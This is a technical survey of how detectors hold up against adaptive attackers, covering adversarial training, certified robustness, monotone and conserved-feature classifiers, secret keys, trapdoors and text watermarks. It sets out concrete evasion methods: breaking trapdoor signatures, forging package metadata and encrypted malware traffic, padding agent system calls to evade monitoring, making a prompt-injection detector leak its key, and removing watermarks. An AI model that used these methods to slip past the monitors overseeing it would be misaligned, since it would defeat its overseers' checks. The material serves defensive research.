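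If the cost of moving from an old state to a new one is max(0, g(new) − g(old)), where g is the cost of reaching a state from nothing, Hardt and colleagues prove that a threshold on g is the best kind of rule. They also give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal threshold from labelled examples. For general costs, they prove that getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

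They also tested the approach on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam. They assumed that removing a web link would hurt the spammer, because the link is often the point of the message, and that adding words would hurt little. Their classifier beat a standard one even with small amounts of simulated gaming and with errors in the assumed levels of harm. However, the researchers simulated the spammers and chose both the true and the mistaken levels.

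The cost assumption is restrictive because, as *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out, it makes moving between any two states free in at least one direction. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, add that solutions designed for perfectly rational, fully informed people are brittle.

Raising the threshold to 300 books also affects honest people. A family with 250 has to buy 50 useless ones. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that the best rule for the institution can place a high burden on individuals. In attack detection, most honest people don't know they need to adapt. If only the cheats bought books, the new threshold would reject every honest family with 200 to 299, just as a stricter spam filter blocks genuine mail.

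### How adversarial training works

Neural networks are too complicated for an exact solution to such a game, so adversarial training approximates one. It usually assumes that the attacker can make any change δ in a set Δ at no cost, and wants whatever is worst for the model. The objective is

minimise over w: average over examples (x, y) of [maximum over δ in Δ of loss(w; x + δ, y)]

Here y is the correct label, and the loss is large when the model is confidently wrong. Training alternates between two steps:

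1. The inner step looks for the change that raises the loss most. A common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. After each move, it brings any change that has become too large back inside Δ.
2. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered example, which keeps its correct label.

The inner step has to run again during training, because changes that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Suppose a spam filter gives both "meeting" and "attached" large negative weights, and the defender retrains it on spam padded with "meeting". The weight of "meeting" rises, but adding "attached" to spam can still fool the filter. A new search would find "attached", and the next round of training would raise its weight too. With a fixed set of attacks, the filter can do well in training by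 learning to recognise only those attacks.

Li and Vorobeychik developed a retraining loop that works with any type of classifier. It trains a classifier, finds the best evasion for each known attack, adds the evasions to the training data and trains again, stopping when it finds no new evasions. In their experiments this usually took 5 to 20 rounds. Because the loop keeps the old evasions, it may avoid the cycling that Dalvi and colleagues saw, where the spammer learned from only the latest round.

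When the loop stops, the training data contain all the earlier evasions and the attacker's best response to the final classifier. The loss the attacker can cause on those examples therefore cannot exceed the training loss, so reducing the training loss limits the loss from attacks. This guarantee holds only if the search finds the attacker's best response, which for most classifiers it can only approximate. It also covers only the kinds of attack included in the model of the attacker. DataSentinel's training alternated between attack and defence too, but a handwritten injection still got past the detector.

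### How robust are the best image classifiers?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, shows what adversarial training has achieved on one narrow problem. Its main test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The attacker has full access to the network and may change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. An attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label.

| Network | Extra training pictures | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
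|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best without extra pictures | None | 86.1% | 58.1% |
| Best of the same design as the ordinary network | 20 million synthetic | 92.2% | 67.7% |
| Best overall, from 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Madry and colleagues made PGD-based adversarial training the standard method, but their result is now mainly of historical interest. The best current network still misclassifies about a quarter of the altered pictures. Among pictures it classifies correctly without alteration, the attack succeeds 21% of the time.

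The accuracy lost on unaltered images has fallen to about 1 percentage point for the best robust network, but this figure understates the loss because that network is much larger than the ordinary one. Between networks of the same design, the gap is 2.6 points, and it might be wider if the ordinary network had also trained on the 20 million extra images used for the robust one. Without extra images, the best robust network is nearly 9 points less accurate than the ordinary one. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, the top entry classifies 75.2% of unaltered images correctly, and its robust accuracy is only 42.7%.

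Computation is harder to compare because the leaderboard doesn't list it. Each move in the inner search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so with seven moves per picture, a common choice, each pass through the data takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. Three entries that the leaderboard describes as focused on fast adversarial training reached robust accuracies of 43% to 45%, close to the 2018 result. The top entry also requires computation to generate its synthetic pictures, and there are 6,000 times as many of these as original training pictures.

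Most RobustBench scores come from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some with full access to the network and some without. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks tailored to a defence, which sometimes give much lower accuracy. One network's robust accuracy fell from 71.3% under AutoAttack to 64.2% under a stronger test.

### Training a detector of AI-written text

An attacker cannot make tiny numerical changes to text, so the inner step has to search over words. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GREATER, a system that trains an attacker and a detector of AI-written text together. The attacker receives only the detector's verdicts. It uses a separate open model to estimate which words matter most, replaces some of them, and then undoes unnecessary replacements. The detector trains on the original and altered texts. Each training step updates both,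 so the attacks get harder as the detector improves.

The table compares attack success rates for GREATER and two detectors trained on fixed sets of altered texts. The five query attacks are existing methods that replace words and use the detector's responses to guide their search.

| Detector's training | Mixed edits | Paraphrasing | Five query attacks | GREATER's own attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
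| No defence | 35% | 71% | 45% to 72% | 97% |
| Fixed set of edited texts | 5% | 55% | 34% to 71% | 87% |
| Fixed set of paraphrases | 32% | 6% | 25% to 70% | 84% |
| GREATER | 9% | 3% | 5% to 6% | 46% |

Training on a fixed set of attacks worked well against the type in that set but much less well against others. GREATER was far better overall, although it was slightly worse against edits than the detector that trained on them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regenerating the attacks, because the three detectors also trained on different kinds of changes. CERT-ED, another defence in the study, held the five query attacks to between 6% and 11% without training against an adapting attacker.

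The average success rate against GREATER across all 16 attack methods was 5.5%, but GREATER's own attacker, which was also the strongest against the undefended detector, succeeded 46% of the time. The average also includes two attacks that succeeded only 1.4% and 0% of the time even without a defence. The 46% figure is more relevant to a defender who expects a capable attacker.

Li and colleagues report that the detector became more robust when they let the attacker make more queries during training. Paraphrasing attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time with the weakest training attacker and 3.5% with the strongest. The benefit also depends on the language model the detector is built on. When they repeated the training with seven other models, paraphrasing attacks succeeded between 2% and 43% of the time.

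### Training a second model to check the first

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, published in November 2026, apply adversarial training to a detector of altered images. They leave an ordinary classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The suspicion score is

1 − verifier's probability for the classifier's answer

Suppose the classifier labels a picture "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.1. The score is 0.9, so the detector probably rejects the picture.

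The inner step has to fool both networks. For a picture with correct label y and a chosen wrong label r, it looks for an altered picture u, within 8/255 of the original, that minimises

classifier's loss for r − verifier's loss for y + 0.05 × signature penalty

The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong label, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct label. The signature penalty is small when the classifier's internal activity looks typical of a genuine picture in class r. In the outer step, the verifier learns to label the altered pictures correctly while keeping its answers on unaltered pictures close to the classifier's.

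Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier against attacks designed with knowledge of it, with its thresholds set to reject about 5% of unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, 57% of the pictures that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. Four older detectors, each facing an attack on its own score, let through 98% to 100% of such pictures. The verifier's AUROC was 0.79, while those of the older detectors were 0.03 or lower, meaning that they almost always rated attacked pictures as less suspicious than unaltered ones.

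Adversarial training accounted for nearly all of this. Without it, the verifier let through 99.8% of attacks. The signatures in the paper's subtitle made detection slightly worse, since only 51% of attacks got through without them. They mainly improved accuracy on unaltered pictures.

The verifier did about equally well against the PGD attack it was trained on and two attacks it had not seen, but all three search the same set of changes, so this is a limited test of generalisation. Here too, the protection didn't carry over to a different set of changes. When an attack could make changes up to an ℓ2 size of 3, 96% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures got past the verifier.

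Even within the set it trained on, the verifier may offer less protection than adversarial training of the classifier. One RobustBench entry with the same type of network, a ResNet-18, classifies 85.7% of unaltered pictures and 52.5% of altered ones correctly, so attacks succeed on 39% of the pictures it would otherwise get right. The tests differ in several ways, but RobustBench's attacker has the easier goal because any wrong label counts as a success. The verifier's main advantage is that a defender can add it to an existing classifier without retraining the classifier.

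### Guarantees from random noise

All these results come from testing particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. Certified robustness replaces the attack with a proof that no change in a given set can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing, a widely used method, runs a classifier on many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee for this method in 2019.

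Suppose a detector of AI-generated pictures says "fake" for a share p of the noisy copies, where p is above one half. The smoothed detector's answer cannot change if the attacker's change has an ℓ2 size below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. If colour values run from 0 to 1, then σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 give a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

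The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. For a change of size d, the share of "fake" answers cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a share. A change of size 0.5 could therefore lower the share from 90% to no less than 61%, which is still a majority. At 0.64 the limit reaches 50%, and the guarantee ends. The proof uses nothing about how the detector works, so it applies to any neural network, however large.

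The defender has to estimate p from a sample. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is above about 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.6. Checking one picture this way takes 10,000 runs of the detector. More noise would increase the radius for the same p, but it hides more of the picture, so the detector makes more mistakes.

A radius of 1.6 is also small. It doesn't cover every change in RobustBench's test, although a person would barely notice most of them. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, as the test allows, gives an ℓ2 size of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The radius of 0.64 doesn't even cover changing one colour value from 0 to 1.

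Other methods can certify the RobustBench set directly, but with much lower accuracy. One network on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.2%, and it gets only 44.7% of unaltered pictures right. Under the strongest attack on it, its accuracy is 32.6%, which is 0.4 percentage points above the proven figure.

A certificate covers only inputs within its radius and gives no information about inputs outside it. Real attackers can often make changes that fall outside the radius, as with any norm ball. Certificates for text have the same limitation. CERT-ED, for example, randomly deletes parts of a text and certifies the answer only against a limited number of edits.

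A certificate also guarantees only that the detector's answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If the detector mistakes a new fake for a real photo, every picture within the certified radius of that fake will also pass as real.

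## Can a detector use only signals that are costly to change?

With adversarial training and certificates, a detector can use any feature, and the defender tries to limit what the attacker gains by changing it. A defender can instead use only features that are hard or expensive for the attacker to change.

### What a change costs

The cost of changing a signal may be money, working time, delay or lost function. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) defines a low-cost feature as one that an attacker can set to any value without much time, effort or money.

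Many features are easy to change in only one direction. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) assessed which way an attacker could easily change each feature of an earlier Windows malware detector. They kept eight of the 13 feature categories, mostly dropping features that were easy to change in both directions. The table shows three of their examples and one from Chen and colleagues.

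| Feature | Cheap change | Costly change |
|---|---|---|
| Library functions a program imports | Adding unused ones | Removing ones it needs |
| A trusted company's digital signature | Losing it | Getting it |
| Followers of a Twitter account | Having few | Having many |
| Internet addresses a program contacts | Any | None |

How often the attacker has to change the signal also matters. An attacker may be able to rewrite a malicious program once and use it against thousands of victims, but a spammer who buys an account with many followers has to buy another to continue once the platform blocks it.

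Training doesn't account for how hard a feature is to change, so the most predictive feature may be among the easiest to forge. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of whether a PDF file names an author. Malicious PDFs often don't, which the paper attributes to attackers' "laziness". Filling in a name takes seconds, but the attackers in the training data had no reason to do it. A feature may therefore be accurate on past attacks partly because attackers hadn't yet needed to change it.

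### Software packages with misleading names

Programmers download much of their code as packages from public registries. In a package confusion attack, someone publishes a malicious package whose name resembles a popular one and waits for people to install it by mistake. *AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for these attacks and tests what happens when the attacker forges a package's metadata.

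The table shows the recall (true positive rate) of detectors that use name similarity plus the features listed. The forgeable metadata is five features, including whether the package lists a licence and a working link to its source code. The temporal signals are the package's age and the times since its last release and last update. "Context" includes features such as the package's popularity, and "content" includes comparisons of its size, files and code with those of the package it seems to imitate. NeupaneDB contains mostly well-documented attacks, and ConfuDB contains harder cases that security analysts had reviewed.

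| Features added to name similarity | NeupaneDB, no forgery | NeupaneDB, forged | ConfuDB, no forgery | ConfuDB, forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgeable metadata | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Temporal, context | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Forgeable metadata, temporal, context | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Temporal, context, content | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| All | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

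The first row clearly shows the risk of relying on features that are easy to forge. The unchanged figures in the second and fourth rows are much weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because those detectors don't use the forged fields. They would have done equally well in this test even if package age had been trivial to fake.

Li and colleagues conclude that adding content features lets a detector keep the forgeable metadata and still be robust. The NeupaneDB results fit this conclusion reasonably well, but on ConfuDB the full detector's recall fell from 0.64 to 0.43 under attack. Leaving out the forgeable metadata improved recall under attack on both datasets and lowered it by at most 0.03 without an attack, so keeping the metadata would be hard to justify.

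The test covered only this one kind of forgery, simulated by changing feature values. It did not include an attacker who inflates a package's download count, or one who makes a near-complete copy of a legitimate package with a small malicious addition. It also did not include an attacker who publishes a harmless package, waits a year and then adds the malicious code. An attacker cannot backdate a package, but waiting takes almost no work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that patiently built-up accounts and small hidden payloads could get past AgentGuard.

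### Encrypted traffic from infected computers

Malware often contacts a server for instructions, which security researchers call command and control (C2). Encryption hides the content of these messages, so detectors look at how the connection is set up and at the timing and volume of the traffic. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An, September 2026) compared these two kinds of signal on 17,577 connections from 62 recordings of real attacks. The attacks used Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that criminals also use.

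An attacker can change the connection settings in minutes by editing configuration files. To disguise the timing and volume, however, the attacker has to send messages less regularly, pad them or add decoy traffic, which makes the channel slower and less stable and uses more bandwidth.

Much of the study is about avoiding data leakage, where information about the test data gets into training. The study put all the connections from one recording in either the training set or the test set, and prepared the features using only the training data. It then deliberately broke the second rule by counting how common each connection fingerprint was across the whole dataset, which raised the F1 score of one settings-based detector by 0.28. Some server fingerprints appeared almost only in malicious traffic, so the counts revealed information about the labels.

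The number of connections also overstates how much evidence there is, because many share the same endpoints. Grouping them by endpoints leaves 2,132 groups. Malicious traffic makes up 55.1% of the connections but only 4.2% of the groups.

For the replacement test, the researchers overwrote features of each malicious connection with values from a randomly chosen benign one. Forging timing and volume cut the F1 score of the detector that used them from 0.856 to 0.077. Detectors using both kinds of signal kept some ability to detect attacks when the attacker forged only one kind. When the attacker forged both, every detector scored about 0.07, while flagging every connection would have scored 0.711. That baseline is high only because most of the connections are malicious, but a score of 0.07 on such data still means the detectors missed more than 90% of attacks.

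Nguyen-Huu and colleagues describe the test as an upper bound on the attacker's power, since it assumes perfect imitation and may create combinations that no real connection would have. However, an attacker who knew the detector might choose better values than random ones, so the test is severe but not a true bound. It also assumes that the attacker can change everything without any drawback, so it shows that the detector fails if someone forges the timing and volume, but not whether an attacker could do so and still achieve their goal. Someone who only needs to send an instruction once a day could probably tolerate a slow channel, while someone stealing a large database might not.

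Combining the signals raises the number of features an attacker must forge from 15 to 54. That number is a poor measure of how hard forgery is, because one edit to a settings file can change many features at once. The detectors were also weak without forgery. At a false positive rate of 1%, one that combined the signals in a single model caught 13.2% of malicious connections, and one that averaged several models' scores caught none.

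### Features the attack needs

Some signals are hard to change because changing them breaks the attack. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if an attacker cannot change it on its own without losing the malicious function. For instance, a PDF that attacks a computer by running a script needs an object that contains the script. In a spam filter, a conserved feature might be the presence of a link or an attachment.

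Tong and colleagues found only eight conserved features among the 6,087 used by SL2013, a detector of malicious PDFs. When they used a standard statistical method to select eight features, only three of those were conserved.

A detector using only the eight conserved features withstood every attempt by EvadeML, a program that automatically rewrites malicious PDFs and checks that they still work. It was less useful on ordinary files, where it missed 11% of malware at a false positive rate of 4%. Benign files can contain scripts too, just as genuine emails contain links, so a feature that attacks need doesn't necessarily distinguish them from benign files.

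Conserved features were more useful as a constraint on adversarial training. The training attack could change any feature except the conserved ones, so the detector wasn't trained on attacks that wouldn't work. The table shows the share of 100 malicious PDFs that EvadeML failed to get past SL2013 and a later detector, Hidost.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 2% |
| Against changes to any feature | 62% | 70% |
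| Against changes to all but conserved features | 87% | 100% |
| Against EvadeML itself | 96% | 98% |

Detectors trained against EvadeML usually caught none of the files from a different attack that only added features, even though this training looks best for SL2013. Detectors trained with conserved features caught all of those files.

An attacker can sometimes easily hide a conserved feature from the detector, even though the attack still needs it. Tong and colleagues wrote the names of important PDF objects in an equivalent form that one detector's software didn't recognise. The files worked as before, but a version of that detector using only conserved features caught none of them. A version trained with the conserved-feature constraint, which also used other features, still caught 98%.

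One response is to measure what an attack does when it runs. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded the requests that AI agents' tools made to the operating system in 4,047 sessions. An attack that steals a password file has to read the file and send it somewhere, however innocent its instructions sound. These records helped detect attacks on their own, and generally helped more when combined with the agent's messages. But many of the detectors used counts and rates of requests, which an attacker can change by adding harmless requests while still stealing the file.

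### Detectors that never give credit for added content

Where a feature is cheap to change in only one direction, the defender can make sure that the cheap direction never helps. A monotone classifier does this. If input x′ has every feature of x and possibly more, then

score(x) ≤ score(x′)

Adding content can therefore raise suspicion but never lower it.

For the linear spam filter, this means that no word may have a negative weight, which stops good word attacks completely. The four office words that got the reworded prize scam past the filter would have a weight of zero, so the scam would still score 4.5, above the threshold of 3, however many of them the scammer added.

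The rule doesn't stop the scammer from removing words that raise the score. If the scammer also rewords "claim", which has a weight of 1.5, the score falls to 3 and the message gets through. Misspelling "prize" so that the filter no longer matches it would lower the score even more.

The monotone filter can block genuine mail that the original filter delivers. Suppose a colleague writes that the form to claim a travel prize is attached and is due at Thursday's meeting. "Prize" and "claim" add 4, and the three office words subtract 1.5, so the original filter scores the email 2.5 and delivers it. The monotone filter subtracts nothing for the office words, so it scores the email 4 and blocks it. Raising the threshold to 4 would deliver the email, but would also let through a scam that contains only "winner" and "claim", which scores 3.5.

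A monotone detector can still use evidence of innocence that attackers cannot easily add. Incer and colleagues treated the absence of a trusted company's signature as suspicious, so a genuine signature lowers the score. Removing the signature only makes a program look worse. (A stolen signing key would defeat this.)

The monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector using all the features. A combined detector, which flagged a program if either type did, caught 73% of malware. This included 56% that its monotone part caught and that attackers could not hide with any change the threat model treats as easy. Accepting a slightly lower detection rate for that guarantee seems worthwhile if many attackers adapt. Microsoft, which has described monotone models based on this work, reports that attackers routinely add clean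 features to malware.

In *More Is Never Less* (November 2026), Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro measured the loss in detection performance for Android malware. The attacker could add up to 100 fragments of code from benign apps. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 without an attack and, for the ordinary version of the detector, the share of previously detected malware that it missed under the strongest attack.

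| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Ordinary version evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% |
| Herzog and colleagues' network | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% |

None of the attacks evaded any monotone version, as is mathematically guaranteed. The relative loss in F1 ranged from 20% for the new network, whose monotone form is called MalSets, to 65% for the standard network. The linear detector, which is the most similar to the spam filter, lost 23%.

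MalSets loses less partly because it can read every feature name, including ones that first appear after training. The other detectors in the table use a fixed list of 10,000 features. If a benign app has all the features of a malicious one, a monotone detector must score the benign app at least as high, so it cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the benign one. Herzog and colleagues found that this affected 32% of malware with the fixed list, but only 3% with all the features.

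Frequent retraining narrows the monotone detector's advantage. When Herzog and colleagues added attacked apps to the monthly training data, the ordinary version of their network had an F1 score of 36.7 under attack, close to the monotone version's 38.4. The ordinary version's score fell to 30.3 when the attacker also made the apps look clearly benign, so that the detector was less likely to pick them for human labelling. A defender who gets reliable new labels every month and faces few adaptive attackers may therefore do better with the ordinary detector.

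The guarantee also depends on choosing suitable features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that an attacker who cannot remove text from a program, and so cannot lower the count of any character, can still lower a character's proportion by adding others. The same paper proves that, with suitable processing of the features, any robust classifier can be written as a monotone one.

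Chen and colleagues propose a less restrictive rule for features that are easy to change. These features can affect borderline cases, but once a detector is confident enough that an input is malicious, no change to them may reverse the classification. A Twitter spam detector trained to satisfy five robustness rules at once had a 5.4% lower true positive rate and a 0.1% higher false positive rate than an ordinary one.

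### When dropping features helps the attacker

Leaving features out can also make a detector easier to evade. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik object to the usual practice of keeping only the most predictive features. Suppose a spam filter keeps "prize", with a weight of 2.5, and drops "award" because "award" is rarer. A scammer can then replace "prize" with "award", which lowers the score by 2.5 without changing what the message means. If the filter had kept "award" with a weight of 1.8, the swap would have lowered the score by only 0.7.

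Li and Vorobeychik tested four types of classifier on email with a simulated attacker who could make such substitutions. The classifiers tended to reach their lowest error with more features when the attacker was present than when it was absent. Extra features that were useless or harmful on ordinary email became useful because they covered the substitutes.

Their simplest remedy is to combine interchangeable features into one, such as "contains any word for a prize". This often beat more specialised defences on one email collection but did relatively poorly on another. Incer and colleagues did something similar with packers, tools that hide a program's contents. They replaced the separate features for each packer with a single feature for using any packer, because an attacker can easily switch between them.

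The objection applies mainly to choosing features by how well they predict past attacks. It is weaker against dropping features that an attacker can set freely, since an adaptive attacker would change those anyway. But it does suggest that a detector should not rely on a few features that are hard to change if the attacker can achieve the same thing in ways those features don't cover.

### Cheaper automation

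Automation makes some of these signals much easier to change, but helps less with others. Incer and colleagues counted removing an imported function as difficult because a programmer would have to find another way to do the same job without breaking the malware. EvadeML already automated part of that work for PDFs by trying up to 20 generations of 48 variants and testing whether each one still worked. Language models that write and test code make it easier to rewrite programs in this way too. They can also reword a scam in more ways than any list of synonyms covers.

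In a hypothetical example, rewriting a program takes 20 hours at $50 an hour and the result works on 1,000 victims, so the attacker pays $1 per victim. If automation replaces that labour with $20 of computing, the cost falls to 2 cents per victim, and the defender can no longer count on the feature being costly to change.

An attacker can use automation to age many packages at once. Automatically publishing a thousand harmless packages today gives the attacker a thousand year-old packages next year, so the wait delays only the start of the campaign. Automation cannot make a package age faster or persuade a trusted company to sign malware. When evading a detector means slowing traffic or giving up function, the loss is harder to avoid because it reduces what each attack achieves.

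A monotone detector also protects the defender much less if attackers can write new programs as easily as they can pad old ones. It covers altered copies of malware it already catches, but new malware may have none of the features it looks for. Incer and colleagues' detector from March 2013 caught 57% of the malware in the scans that immediately followed, but 44% of the malware in scans from June 2014, while its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%.

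## Can a detector rely on a secret the attacker does not know?

If a defender cannot find a signal that is hard for the attacker to change, they can try to hide which signal the detector uses. By Kerckhoffs' principle, the secret should be a key the defender can easily replace, rather than the detector's design, because a leaked design exposes every copy of the detector.

Keeping a detector's design secret may not protect it much even before the design leaks, since Nasr and colleagues' search attack usually beat MELON without any information about how the defence worked. A secret key can also fail if the attacker can get the system to use it for them. In known-answer detection, for example, an injection can make the model return the key.

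### Learning a detector from its decisions

An attacker who sees enough of a detector's decisions can often copy it. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a defender can learn a detector efficiently from examples, an attacker can learn it efficiently from its decisions. The attacker collects inputs, labels them with the detector's decisions, and runs the same kind of learning algorithm. The attacker's task is easier in one respect, because the detector itself is a rule of the right type that fits these labels perfectly, while the defender had no guarantee that any such rule would fit the true labels.

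The defender can make copying less accurate by choosing at random between two detectors for each input. If the detectors disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the system uses one of them with probability p, the attacker's best copy still gets this share of verdicts wrong:

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

With 10% disagreement and a fair coin, the copy is wrong 5% of the time.

Vorobeychik and Li then asked which p is best for the defender. In a targeted attack, the attacker designs an input to evade one of the two detectors. The attack works if the system uses that detector, or if the other detector makes the same mistake. A sensible attacker targets whichever detector the system uses more often, so the defender does best by choosing each with probability 1/2, however accurate the detectors are. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

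Choosing between two detectors with a coin flip helps only a little if both are good. Two detectors that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so the coin flip lowers the attacker's success rate only from 100% to 95%. An attacker who can find an input that both detectors miss still succeeds every time.

For indiscriminate attacks, which don't exploit one detector's particular mistakes, the best policy was usually to use the more accurate detector every time rather than randomise. Choosing between the two detectors with equal probability was sometimes better because it could draw the attacker towards the one that was harder to attack. Unequal probabilities were rarely best in these models.

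### A secret subset of features

A defender can hide which features a detector uses by choosing them at random. Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, tried this on detectors that look for signs of contrast adjustment or median-filter smoothing in photos. The full detector uses 686 features describing differences between neighbouring pixels, and the defender trains the secret detector on only a random subset of them. The attacker knows everything except the subset, so alters the photo to fool the full detector and hopes that it fools the secret one too.

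The table shows the share of edited photos that each detector missed. The ranges cover attacks of different strengths.

| Edit | All features, no attack | All features, attacked | 20 secret features, no attack | 20 secret features, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast adjustment | 0% | 100% | 1.3% | 36% to 55% |
| Median filter | 0% | 100% | 0% | 29% to 59% |

The secret detectors lost almost no accuracy on unattacked photos, and false alarms stayed near zero. The attack became less reliable because it combined many small changes to suit the full detector. A detector that uses only 20 of the full detector's features weights them differently, so the same changes may move its score too little or in the wrong direction.

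Keeping a detector's choice of features secret gives much less protection than an encryption key with as many possible values. There are about 10³⁸ ways to choose 20 features from 686, roughly as many as there are 127-bit keys. But an attack designed for the wrong set of features still worked between 29% and 59% of the time, whereas a nearly correct encryption key is useless.

Chen and colleagues also tried an attacker who trains 50 or 100 detectors on random subsets of the features and attacks their average. The attack worked about as well as attacking the full detector, and it improved with more detectors. They assumed the attacker could not query the secret detector. If the subset stayed fixed, an attacker with enough queries could probably learn to copy the detector without identifying the features it uses.

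### Trapdoors that attract attacks

Some defenders plant a weakness for attackers to find. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, call such weaknesses trapdoors and build them in three steps:

1. The defender adds a faint pattern to some training pictures and labels them all with one class, such as "truck". The network learns to label nearly any picture with that pattern "truck".
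2. The defender records the network's average internal activity on pictures with the pattern. This is the trapdoor's signature.
3. When the network labels a new picture "truck", the defender compares its internal activity with the signature and flags the picture if the two are too similar.

An attacker searching for a small change that produces the label "truck" will probably find the planted shortcut, or trapdoor, because it is easier to find than any natural weakness. With a trapdoor for every class, the detector caught at least 94% of attacked pictures at a 5% false positive rate, across four image tasks and six standard attacks. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most about one percentage point. Copying the network through queries didn't help the attacker, because the copy also contained the trapdoors.

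However, the six attacks ignored the detector. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, designed an attack that also avoided the signature. Minimising a weighted sum of the losses for fooling the classifier and avoiding the signature, as in the adaptive test described earlier, reduced the AUROC to 0.46. A fixed weight can waste much of the allowed change on one aim, so Carlini switched between them, working on avoiding the signature whenever the picture already fooled the classifier. This reduced the AUROC to 0.02, and the detector caught none of the adversarial pictures at a 10% false positive rate.

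Carlini pointed out that an attacker who doesn't know the signature can estimate it by running ordinary attacks on many pictures and averaging the network's internal activity on the results. The better the trapdoors attract attacks, the more closely this average matches the signature.

Shan and colleagues responded by comparing only a random 5% of the network's neurons, which the defender can change at any time. On handwritten digits, this cut the attack success rate from nearly 90% to 40% when the attacker knew the signature. When the attacker had to estimate the signature, combining this with several trapdoors per class brought the rate below 40%. They described these results as preliminary.

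Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) later broke a randomised version of the trapdoor defence in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Their attack had a 100% success rate at a 5% false positive rate, compared with the 2% success rate originally reported. Even with a threshold that flagged half of all clean pictures, it succeeded at least 92% of the time. They gave the attacker direct access to the detector, so the test shows that trapdoors fail once the attacker knows the secret. It does not show how well a frequently changed secret would work. The defender can replace an exposed trapdoor only by retraining the network.

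### Watermarks and a token-count test

With a watermark, the defender uses a key to plant a signal in the content itself. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, describe a common design for text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The key divides all tokens into a green list and a red list, and the model slightly favours green tokens as it writes. Someone with the key can then count them:

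z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of green tokens expected in unmarked text. z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the expected count, γT.

Suppose γ is one half and a text has 200 tokens. Unmarked text would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A count of 140 gives a z of 5.7, which unmarked text would reach by chance about once in 130 million times. (This treats tokens as independent coin flips, so a text that keeps repeating one green phrase could mislead the test.)

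If someone who doesn't know the key replaces half the tokens, about 70 of the 100 remaining tokens are green, and so are about 50 of the 100 new ones. The total of 120 gives a z of 2.8, so a detector with a threshold of 4 misses the text. But a text four times as long would have 480 green tokens out of 800 after the same editing, and its z would be 5.7 again. The watermark in a longer text can therefore survive heavier editing. Very predictable text can hardly carry a watermark at all, because the model has little choice of tokens.

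### Removal and forgery

An attacker may want to remove a watermark or forge one. Removing it hides that a machine produced the content, as when a student paraphrases an AI-written essay. Forging one makes other content look watermarked, for instance to blame a company for text its model never wrote.

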